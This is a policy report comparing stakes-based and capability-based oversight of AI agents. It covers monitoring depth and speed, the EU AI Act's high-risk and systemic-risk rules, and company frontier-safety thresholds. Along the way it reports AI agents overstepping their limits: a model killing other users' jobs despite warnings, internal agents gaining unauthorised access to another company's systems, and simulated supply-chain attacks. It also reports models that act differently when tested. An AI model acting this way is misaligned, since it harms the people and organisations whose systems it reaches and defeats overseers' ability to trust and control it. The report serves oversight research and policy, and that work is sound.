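# Should Oversight of AI Agents Scale with Task Stakes or with Model Capability?

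## What oversight intensity is and what it can be scaled to

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out a task by taking actions, such as opening files, running code, sending messages and calling other software. It often takes many steps, usually without a person approving each one. Organisations that deploy agents need some form of oversight, because agents make mistakes and sometimes act outside their instructions. But oversight takes time and effort, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that it can undermine the main benefit of agents, their ability to work on their own. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that following an agent too closely made them more "a maintainer of AI" than a user of it.

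Legislators, companies and individual users therefore need a rule for deciding what to oversee closely. One common rule, the stakes rule, scales oversight to the harm that would result if the task went wrong. Another, the capability rule, scales it to what the model can do, whatever its current task.

Scaling oversight with stakes and scaling it with capability can lead to opposite priorities. Suppose a bank uses a small, weak model that can only read a loan application and return a score. A software company, meanwhile, uses one of the strongest models on the market to book rooms and move meetings for its employees. This agent works under the login of the manager who set it up, so it can also read mail, open shared drives and reach internal systems. A bad loan score may lose the bank money or keep an applicant from getting a home, while a badly placed meeting wastes ten minutes. A stakes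 rule would therefore give more oversight to the bank's model, while a capability rule would give more to the calendar agent.

The calendar agent's broad access is realistic. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), which gathers the concerns of people who govern AI inside companies, reports that enterprise agents usually run with the permissions of whoever created them. A governance professional in healthcare said that, as a result, a colleague with no right to see patient records can get them by using an agent whose creator has that right.

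### The parts of oversight intensity

Oversight intensity is how much people and automated systems watch an AI system. Its parts are coverage, depth, speed and the power to intervene. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves "control" for measures that act before or during operation, and "oversight" for governance and for review after the fact. Oversight intensity here covers both, since the power to stop an agent in the middle of a task is control in that paper's sense.

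Coverage is the share of a model's activity, across all settings, on which monitoring runs. The trade news site IT Brief UK reported that less than 0.1% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents fell outside monitoring, mainly in bespoke or local setups. That is very high coverage, but the unmonitored traffic is not a random sample, and unusual setups may have unusual access. High coverage also does not guarantee that anyone would notice a problem. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes claims that independent evaluators could test inside AI companies. It separates the claim that monitors run in every internal deployment context from the claim that those monitors would detect a rogue deployment.

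A monitor is an automated system, often itself a language model, that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and flags problems. Depth is how much evidence a monitor or a person examines, and how thoroughly. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the available evidence: the model's internal computations, the reasoning text it produces before answering, its actions on the outside world, and the messages agents exchange. Few organisations can examine all of this for every run, so they tend to review in layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a sequence of probes on the model's internal activations, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and, finally, human response.

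Speed is the delay between an action and its review. *Recursive Governance* (2026), which proposes a scoring scheme for agent risk, describes five levels. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, actions go ahead after a timeout unless a person steps in. At the third, someone reads the logs once a day. At the fourth, staff see only the exceptions that the system escalates, and at the fifth, nobody reviews individual actions. Slow review can still uncover a pattern of sabotage, but it will usually come too late to prevent a deletion. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes an example, in which AI companies have monitors go through transcripts of agents' work, and human reviewers then judge the flagged cases and choose a response.

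The power to intervene determines what a reviewer can do with a finding. The strongest form of this power is blocking an agent's action before it causes harm, as do the monitors that Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that when an agent asks a person only after doing something irreversible, the exchange is "notification rather than control". Rollbacks and emergency switches do not help once a confidential file has been sent outside the organization.

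An organisation can do well on one part of oversight and badly on another. For example, the software company could monitor every action of its calendar agent but show the monitor only the name of each tool, not its inputs, and have someone read the alerts only on Mondays. It could truthfully report full coverage, but it might miss a leak or learn of it up to a week late.

### Stakes, capability, access, propensity and reachable harm

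Arguments about where to direct oversight often run together several quantities that can move independently.

Task stakes are the harm that follows if the agent does its assigned task badly. For the loan model, that harm might be a default or the refusal of a creditworthy applicant. For the calendar agent, it is a missed meeting.

Capability is what a model can do when it tries, whether or not its task calls for it. A strong model used to reschedule meetings may also be able to find and exploit flaws in software, and its scheduling work would not reveal this.

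Access is the tools, credentials, networks and data an agent can reach in a given deployment. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides it into affordances (what the agent can technically reach) and permissions (what it is authorised to do). For example, an agent may be able to open a social media site and read posts but not have permission to publish any. Access is easy to undercount. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a list of the tools named in an agent's instructions will miss the authority that comes from its surroundings, such as other services that will act on its behalf.

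Propensity is how likely a model is to take a harmful action in a given setting. Two equally skilled models might both find that they lack permission for a file they need, and one reports the problem while the other searches the system for somebody else's password. Capability tests will not detect this difference in propensity. *PropensityBench* (2025), which gives models dangerous tools and pressures them to use those tools, found that general capability was "largely decoupled" from propensity for unsafe behaviour. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reached a compatible result with milder traits, such as risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions beyond one's knowledge. Systems with similar capability profiles differed in these traits, and the differences predicted how well they did on tasks.

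Reachable harm is the worst damage an agent could do with its capability and access, including damage outside its task. For the calendar agent, it might be the loss of a shared drive or the release of customer records. Software engineers use the related term "blast radius", which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* defines as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach without further authorisation. A weak model with an administrator's password can do far more damage than a very strong model in a sealed environment. Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023) similarly argues that the opportunities available to a system determine which of its capabilities it can exercise.

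Unlike task stakes, reachable harm is hard to estimate from a description of the job. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) shows why even a full list of permissions may mislead. Permissions that look harmless individually can form a dangerous chain. An agent with no access to sensitive data may also have the authority to approve someone else's access. For example, a calendar agent might be unable to open the payroll folder but able to add people to the group that can.

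An AI agent can cause far more damage than the stakes of its task suggest. The *Claude Mythos Preview system card* describes a case at the AI company Anthropic in which a researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation job that had stopped producing useful results. Failing at this task would have wasted only a little computing time. But the model ended the job in a way that took down every similar job that any user was running, despite specific warnings to be careful.

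### Expected harm in two terms

AISI observes in its *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring that potential harm grows with an agent's access and with the stakes of its task, if the agent acts incorrectly or goes beyond its instructions. Those are two routes to harm, and a simple model gives each its own term:

expected harm = number of runs × [(chance of a task error × task stakes) + (chance of an out-of-task action × reachable harm)]

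A run is one completed assignment, such as scoring one application or handling one calendar request. The first term covers damage from doing the job badly, and the second covers damage that doing the job badly could not cause, as with the evaluation jobs at Anthropic.

An agent's propensity affects the chance of an out-of-task action, but outsiders can also cause one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) discusses the "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker tricks an agent that holds valid credentials into misusing them. Out-of-task actions have already occurred, as when OpenAI's internal agents gained unauthorised access in 2026 to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026, *Suspicious Minds*).

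The figures below are illustrative. They assume that the loan model, which can only return a number, has no out-of-task actions open to it.

| Deployment | Runs | Harm from task errors | Harm from out-of-task actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan scoring | 10,000 | 1% × $1,000 per run = $100,000 | None | $100,000 |
| Calendar agent, broad access | 1,000,000 | 0.1% × $1 per run = $1,000 | One in a million × $5 million per run = $5,000,000 | $5,001,000 |
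| Calendar agent, restricted access | 1,000,000 | 0.1% × $1 per run = $1,000 | One in a million × $1,000 per run = $1,000 | $2,000 |

With broad access, the calendar agent carries about fifty times the expected harm of the loan model, and almost none of that harm comes from calendar mistakes. Much of the difference arises because the calendar agent runs more often. Expected harm per run is higher for the loan model, at $10 against about $5. An auditor with time to check only one run should pick a loan application, while an executive asking which deployment could cost the organisation most should look at the calendar agent.

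The last row shows the effect of restricting the agent's access rather than watching it more closely. Suppose the company gives the agent its own account that can only read and edit calendars, so that the worst it can do costs $1,000. Expected harm falls to $2,000, a fiftieth of the loan model's, even though the model is just as capable as before and just as prone to misbehave. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that this kind of measure should keep working as models improve, because an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however well it reasons or evades.

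*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) notes that tighter containment makes an agent less useful, and its target is the tightest setting that still lets the agent do its job. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends particularly strict permissions, which expire when the task ends, for high-stakes domains such as healthcare. Based on the numbers above, an agent with a trivial task can need such permissions just as much.

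### Why greater capability does not settle the matter

A more capable model usually makes fewer mistakes at its task, which lowers the first term. For example, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the International AI Safety Report, says that hallucinations, in which a model states falsehoods as fact, have become less common. Greater capability can also raise the second term, because the model can do more with whatever access it has.

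Suppose both organisations in the example upgrade their models and the rate of task errors halves. This reduces expected harm by $50,000 at the bank and $500 at the software company. The upgrade adds no expected harm at the bank, because its model still has no access to anything. But if the software company's new model could do $6 million of damage where the old one could do $5 million, the upgrade also adds $1 million to that company's expected harm. The bank therefore has a reason to reduce oversight after the upgrade, while the software company has a reason to increase it.

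Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* described a real case of this kind in April 2026. It called Claude Mythos Preview apparently the best-aligned model the company had released, meaning the one whose behaviour best matched what its developers intended, but put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model was more capable, particularly at getting around restrictions, and people used it more autonomously. Anthropic compares this to mountaineering, where a careful, seasoned guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice because clients follow the seasoned guide up harder mountains. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes this comparison.

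In that case, risk rose even though propensity improved. But propensity does not always improve. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had. Simulations do not establish how often this happens in ordinary use, but the result is evidence against assuming that newer models will behave better.

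### What each rule leaves out

In law and company policy, the stakes rule usually takes the form of a use-based tier, which sets obligations according to what people use a system for. The capability rule takes the form of a capability threshold, which triggers extra duties or safeguards when a system reaches a set level of measured ability, or of training compute as a proxy for ability. The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of rule. Individual users tend to follow something closer to an unwritten stakes rule. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* adjusted how closely they watched their agents based on the risk and complexity of the task, as well as on trust and time pressure.

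Neither rule, in its pure form, takes in more than part of the model.

| Quantity | Does a stakes rule use it? | Does a capability rule use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | No | No |
| Chance of a task error | Sometimes | Only indirectly, since capable models err less |
| Task stakes | Yes | No |
| Chance of an out-of-task action | No | No |
| Reachable harm | No | In part: capability but not access |

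A blind spot is a deployment that a rule places in a low tier although its reachable harm is large. The calendar agent with broad access is a blind spot of the stakes rule. The capability rule has different blind spots. It would give no extra scrutiny to an older, cheaper model that falls below every threshold but holds the credentials to delete a company's customer database. Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly objects that the model alone is a poor target for regulation, because powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software.

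The definition of a blind spot refers to reachable harm and leaves out probability because an organisation can often establish what an agent can reach, but seldom how likely the agent is to misuse that access. Some blind spots will therefore be deployments in which nothing ever goes wrong. Closely monitoring a powerful model that can reach nothing of value is the opposite error, which wastes money but is not a blind spot.

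Oversight can also scale with other quantities. Apollo Research argued in 2023 that auditing should be proportional to both capabilities and available affordances, which comes close to scaling it to reachable harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* would match human intervention to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action. The calendar agent could then move meetings unattended but would need a person's approval before it shared a file outside the company. This works only if the deployer can recognise sensitive actions in advance.

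### Limits of the model

The greatest weakness of the two-term model is that nobody knows the chance of an out-of-task action, and the ranking in the example depends on it. If the calendar agent misbehaved once in 50 million runs instead of once in a million, its expected harm would drop to roughly that of the loan model. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 50 million, a tester would need about 150 million runs without an incident. Even then, the tester would be assuming that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does at work, and the press release for the International AI Safety Report warns that some models can tell the two apart and change their behaviour.

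*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds the same difficulty across the field. Engineers who estimate the risk of a nuclear accident assume they can broadly list the ways a plant might fail. No such list is available for general-purpose AI systems, because they operate in open-ended environments, and experts dispute both the scenarios and their probabilities.

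The model also assumes that every out-of-task action does the worst possible damage, which overstates the total because most such actions will do far less. But it reports only an average, which can understate the danger. A million runs of one AI model share the same flaws, so failures may happen together, and a company that could absorb $5 million spread over many years might not survive losing it several times in a week.

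Some harms have no agreed price. The $1,000 for a loan error may be a fair estimate of the bank's loss, but it captures little of the harm to a family that loses its home, and a leaked medical record or a death is even harder to price. Harm can also occur without an error. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that a technically successful task can still distribute burdens unfairly or violate someone's rights. A loan model that predicts defaults accurately by relying on where applicants live could do this, and neither term of the formula would account for it.

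## The EU AI Act: rules by use and rules by model

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, uses both approaches. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot or agent, can competently do many different tasks. A system is the product people use, and it adds at least an interface to a model.

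The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed in 2021 to sort AI systems by risk. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models. The EU published the final text in July 2024.

The two sets of rules apply to different companies. The rules for systems apply mainly to the provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. The rules for models apply only to what this report calls the model developer, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market.

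### Four tiers for AI systems

The Act sorts systems into four tiers by use. The top tier covers prohibited practices, such as inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The second tier covers high-risk systems, and the third covers systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots, whose users must be told that they are dealing with a machine. All other systems count as minimal risk, and the European Commission states that the Act sets no obligations for them. When the Act was proposed, one estimate put 85% of all AI systems in this last tier.

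Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first applies if the system is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. The second applies to the uses listed in Annex III, which spans eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within these areas, only the specific uses listed count.

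Annex III includes systems that judge the creditworthiness of individuals, so the bank's loan model in the earlier example is high-risk if it scores people, but not if it scores companies from their accounts. The loan model is small, weak and cut off from everything else at the bank, but none of that affects its tier. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make intended purpose the only relevant test for Annex III, so having a loan officer approve each score does not lower the tier either.

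Under Article 6(3), providers can claim an exemption for a system that does only minor work within a listed use. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect departures from past patterns of decisions, or prepare for a later assessment. Software that sorts university applications by level of study could qualify, but software that ranks the applicants could not. The bank's supplier could not use the exemption because it excludes any system that profiles people, and predicting whether someone will repay a loan is profiling.

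### What providers and deployers of high-risk systems must monitor

Most of the Act's monitoring duties apply to the high-risk tier. The bank's supplier must design the loan model so that it logs events automatically and people can oversee it while it runs. After the sale, the supplier must run a post-market monitoring system, collecting and analysing data on the model's performance in use according to a written plan. The supplier must also report serious incidents to the authorities and correct faults.

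The bank, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Article 14 requires a design that lets these people understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the bank to monitor the system as its instructions describe and to keep the logs the bank controls for at least six months. If the bank has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that financial law already imposes.

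These duties concern coverage, depth and the power to intervene, but the Act does not set amounts, such as the share of loan decisions a person must check or how soon they must check them. The European Commission says oversight should be proportionate to the system's risk, its level of autonomy and the context of use. Within the high-risk tier, an agent that acts alone should therefore get closer oversight than a model that returns a score.

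None of this binds the bank yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in an amending regulation dated 8 July 2026. Under the new Article 113, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. According to the regulation's preamble, the EU postponed the rules because technical standards and guidance were late, member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs. Some of the Commission's answers to the public, saved in April 2026, give the old dates.

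Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market when they begin only if its design later changes significantly. Further copies of the same model share this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. But if the supplier put its loan model on the market in November 2027 and never changed the design significantly, a private bank could keep using it without the duties ever applying to it.

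The amending regulation also loosened the rules on monitoring plans. The Commission originally had to impose a common template. It must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. The change is meant to let providers fit their monitoring to their own organisations.

### How intended purpose sets an agent's tier

The Act has no separate tier for agents. The European Commission expects an agent to contain at least one general-purpose model and typically to count as an AI system, so both sets of rules can apply to it. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary. In April 2026 the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems, according to *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

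An agent's tier therefore depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. In the two-term model of expected harm, this classification follows task stakes and does not account for out-of-task actions. Providers of high-risk systems must plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but the Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose, so it does not by itself make a system high-risk.

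General-purpose products are harder to classify because their makers often avoid naming a purpose. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. An agent advertised as an assistant for every job in a company, with no such exclusion, would therefore be high-risk even if no customer ever used it to screen job applicants. Forbidding such screening in the terms of service would not change this if the vendor's advertisements showed the agent doing it.

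The Commission applies this reasoning particularly where the system's capabilities make high-risk uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Capability therefore has some effect on the tier. A stronger model can do more of the jobs in Annex III, so its vendor must state the product's limits more carefully. But the test still covers only the jobs that customers might give the agent, not what the agent might do on its own with a manager's password.

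Vendors also cannot avoid the high-risk tier by dividing a job among several agents. If one agent collects performance ratings, a second ranks the staff and a third assigns their shifts, the European Commission would treat all three as a single high-risk system. A component can stay outside that system if it is separable and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

These guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission published them on 19 May 2026, and as of early December they still appear to be a draft. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

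### The threshold and the duties for models

The model rules use thresholds of training computation. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Article 51 creates a higher class, general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

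By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token of training data (a word or part of one). With 17 trillion tokens, a model of one billion parameters would need about 10^23 operations, and a model of 100 billion parameters about 10^25. A developer can make this estimate before training begins but can measure capabilities only once there is a model to test. The Commission expects developers to make the estimate before a large training run. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will.

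A developer can challenge the presumption with evidence that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but the duties apply until the Commission accepts the argument. Pointing to safeguards will generally not work. In the Commission's view, safeguards can reduce a model's systemic risk to an acceptable level but do not remove it, so the model stays in the class. In this respect the classification resembles a pure capability rule.

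The Commission can also place a model in the class by decision, even if its training used less computation than the threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, training data, benchmark performance and number of users. They also include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, which the Commission says can be decisive for the models behind agents. The criterion about tools is the closest the model rules come to covering what an agent can access. But it applies to the model in general, and doesn't depend on whether a particular employer gives an agent access to one calendar or to every shared drive.

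Article 55 places four duties on the developer of a model classified as having systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that could come from the model's development, release or use. It must track, document and report serious incidents, and it must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion.

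A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission also counts serious security breaches, such as a model copying its own parameters to somewhere outside the developer's control.

Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice or by showing that they use other adequate means. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how the code assigns responsibility for managing systemic risk within the developer's organisation. The code requires developers to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It also requires them to give the people responsible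 enough staff, money, information and computing power. These responsibilities cover the model's systemic risks wherever customers use the model.

Unlike the high-risk rules, the model rules already apply. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, they took effect in August 2025, and the AI Office, a part of the Commission, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats all versions that a developer derives from one large training run as the same model, so a release under a new name may still get the extra time.

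### An office assistant under both sets of rules

Suppose a software company buys an office assistant with the same broad access as the earlier calendar agent. The vendor built the assistant on another company's model, which was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. The assistant books rooms, moves meetings, drafts mail and files documents.

The assistant involves no prohibited practice and is not part of a product under Annex I. Annex III is harder to rule out because it covers employment. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, allocating office space and assigning tasks by workers' reported availability are not among the listed uses. But a system that refuses leave is high-risk, because refusing leave is a decision about the terms of someone's employment. A system that assigns work by how quickly people respond to messages is also high-risk. Booking rooms and moving meetings are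 not high-risk uses.

The vendor must also keep high-risk uses out of its instructions and advertising. If it does, but the software company starts using the assistant to rank job applicants anyway, the company has changed the assistant's intended purpose and takes on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. It has no such duties as long as it uses the assistant as sold.

The transparency rules apply if the assistant writes to people. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* explains that the notice telling people they are dealing with an AI must come at the start of the first interaction, unless this is already obvious. An agent that communicates only with other machines needs no notice. CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* reports that providers must also add machine-readable marks to content that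 AI generates or alters. This may cover some of the mail the assistant drafts.

The rules for models apply to the company that trained the underlying model, because the 3 × 10^25 operations used in training exceed the threshold. They would apply to the vendor only if it changed the model substantially. The European Commission's indicative limit for a substantial change is one third of the original training computation, here 10^25 operations. Adapting a model to office work normally takes far less. The software company is not a model developer either, and it does not have to check whether the developer complies.

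| Who | Main duties under the AI Act | Must they watch this assistant at work? |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, keep the model secure | No |
| Vendor | Tell people they are dealing with AI, mark generated content, support its staff's understanding of AI | No |
| Software company | Support its staff's understanding of AI | No |
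| AI Office | Enforce the model developer's duties | No |
| National authority | Enforce the duties of the vendor and the software company | No |

The AI Act therefore does not require anyone to watch this assistant in operation. The model developer has the closest duty, since it must mitigate systemic risks, including those from the model's use, and the code of practice includes monitoring after release. But a developer can meet that duty by looking for large-scale dangers across all its customers, without reviewing what one assistant does with one company's files, which it may have no right to see.

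If the assistant deletes a shared drive, the developer would have to report the deletion only if it caused serious harm to property or met another part of the definition, and only after learning about it. The AI Act does not require the software company to tell the developer. If the assistant sends customer records to a stranger, data-protection law may require the company to notify the authorities, but only after someone notices the leak.

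Once the high-risk rules apply to the loan model, it will have trained overseers, logs and a monitoring plan, although its expected harm in the earlier figures was far lower than the assistant's. The AI Act will still require none of these for the assistant, even though the assistant's model is above the Act's capability threshold. The rules for models place duties on the developer, and the rules for systems depend on the intended purpose. Neither set of rules depends on what the software company has connected the assistant to.

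If one company makes both the model and the assistant, the AI Office alone supervises both under Article 75, as amended in July 2026, with exceptions that include products under Annex I and critical infrastructure. The AI Office can demand access to the system, inspect premises and impose fines. It could therefore compare the developer's test results for the model with how the company presents the assistant. But it can enforce only existing duties, and the amendment adds no duty to monitor a minimal-risk assistant. The software company that uses the assistant remains under the supervision of its national authority.

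The European Commission considers that a company places a model on the market by using it internally, at least if that use is essential to a product or service for others in the EU or affects the rights of people there. A developer whose internal agents help run its public service could therefore have the systemic-risk duties for a model it has never released.

### Fixed uses and self-classification

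The Commission must review Annex III every year and can add uses without new legislation, which addresses the objection that a closed list will fall behind the technology. The Commission also argues that a narrow list keeps the rules proportionate and spares most systems an unnecessary burden.

This answer works for some gaps, but not for the office assistant. Article 7 allows the Commission to add uses only within the eight existing areas, which do not include general office work. Even a wider power would help little, because most office assistants cannot reach anything valuable, and listing "office assistance" as a high-risk use would cover huge numbers of harmless tools. Legislators would need a criterion based on access to pick out the dangerous ones, and a list of uses cannot provide one.

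The July 2026 amendments to the Act include a rule about use that takes capability into account. From 2 December 2026, they prohibit systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards and whose design or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result. A vendor therefore cannot escape the ban by advertising a different purpose. The Act has no similar provision for agents that could misuse their access.

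Another concern is that providers classify their own systems and save money by concluding that they are not high-risk. The European Commission points to several safeguards. Providers must read the exemptions narrowly, document their reasoning before release and register exempted systems in an EU database. Authorities can reassess a system, order corrections and penalize providers that misclassify systems to avoid the rules.

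The amending regulation slightly weakened one of these safeguards by shortening the database entry. Providers no longer have to summarize their grounds for claiming the exemption in the entry, but they must still keep the full assessment and supply it on request. The European Union said the change would cut costs without reducing protection.

A larger gap concerns systems that never enter the exemption procedure. The duties to document and register apply to a provider whose system falls under Annex III but qualifies for an exemption. A vendor that concludes its office assistant falls outside Annex III does not have to file anything. An authority browsing the database would find the university's sorting software but would probably learn of the assistant only through a complaint or an incident.

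### The dispute over the 10^25 threshold

Critics of the model rules say the threshold is out of date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models were likely to exceed it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The July amendments did not change Article 51.

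The case for raising the threshold rests partly on the Act's own definition. Systemic-risk models are supposed to match or exceed the most advanced models, which keep improving while the threshold stays at 10^25. Each year, more models are therefore presumed to pose systemic risk without meeting the definition. Their developers must evaluate them and report incidents under rules designed for the strongest models, and the AI Office must divide its attention among more companies.

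One reply is that the Commission can already adjust the threshold, and the Act requires it to do so when technology makes this necessary. Another is that developers of ordinary models can contest the presumption in the meantime. A third is that a model does not become less dangerous because others have overtaken it. If a model could help someone attack a power grid in 2024, it may still be able to in 2026, unless defences have improved. The third reply is the strongest on safety grounds, but it supports a fixed standard of dangerous capability, and the Act uses a relative one.

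The threshold can also miss capable models. Under the European Commission's counting rules, a developer that trains a small model on a larger model's output does not have to count the computation used to train the larger model. It must count the computation used to generate the data, but only if the data are not public. The small model could therefore gain some of the larger model's ability while staying below the threshold. The Commission could still designate the small model under Annex XIII, but it would first have to find out how capable the model is.

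Some US state laws also set their own thresholds for training computation. Raising the EU threshold would help with the first problem and worsen the second. If the EU raised it to 10^26, the office assistant's model, at 3 × 10^25, would lose its presumed systemic-risk status. Unless the Commission designated the model individually, its developer would no longer have to test it for systemic risks or report serious incidents under Article 55. The software company would still have no duty to monitor the assistant.

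## Capability thresholds in company policies and US state law

The EU's rules for models require developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but let them choose much of the method. The leading developers already had their own methods. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied safeguards to what its models could do. OpenAI followed later that year, and Google DeepMind in 2024. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such company policies became a foundation for the EU AI Act and for two US state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

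These policies and state laws cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and very severe harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon. An agent that leaks one company's customer records would not normally cause harm that severe.

### How a capability threshold works

A company first works out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, then identifies the minimum capability the model would need to do so. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls this minimum a critical capability level. For cyberattacks, a model reaches it if it can help attackers with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional expected harm.

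The company then builds tests for that ability and compares each new model's results with the level. Because models improve between tests, the company needs a safety margin. Google DeepMind, for example, sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels so that it can prepare safeguards before a model becomes dangerous.

Suppose a company considers a model dangerous once it can complete 60% of a set of simulated network intrusions. It tests every six months, and scores have been rising by four percentage points a month. A model could gain 24 points between tests, so the company should set its alert at 36%. If progress doubles to eight points a month, the alert must drop to 12%, a level that many harmless models may reach. The company could test more often, but thorough tests take time. Anthropic once required a fixed margin and dropped it in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature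 to determine how large the margin should be.

Crossing the threshold triggers safeguards, which come in three main kinds. The company can secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's controls. It can limit public release, for example by blocking dangerous requests or serving only approved customers. It can also monitor its own use of the model, in case the model misbehaves while doing the company's work.

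Securing a model's weights does not increase oversight of what an agent does, so a company can respond to a capability threshold with much better security and still monitor its own agents no more closely than before.

The effect of a capability threshold also depends on what the company does when test results are unclear. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI found that the tests and expert assessments no longer justified assuming that Astra lacked these capabilities, though it had not shown that Astra had them.

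### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It sets four thresholds and describes what Anthropic itself plans to do for each.

| Threshold | What crosses it | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | A model that significantly helps people with basic technical training | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls, searches for ways around the filters, security controls |
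| New types of chemical or biological weapon | A model that can replace the few experts able to design them | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Systems with heavy responsibilities, extensive access and some ability to act covertly | Public reports on capability, propensity, monitoring and risk |
| Automated research and development | Models that replace the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress | Comprehensive internal logs, security research, alignment assessments, outside review |

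The policy's table also lists a second set of safeguards, which Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt alone. The first version of the policy was stricter. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. It still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

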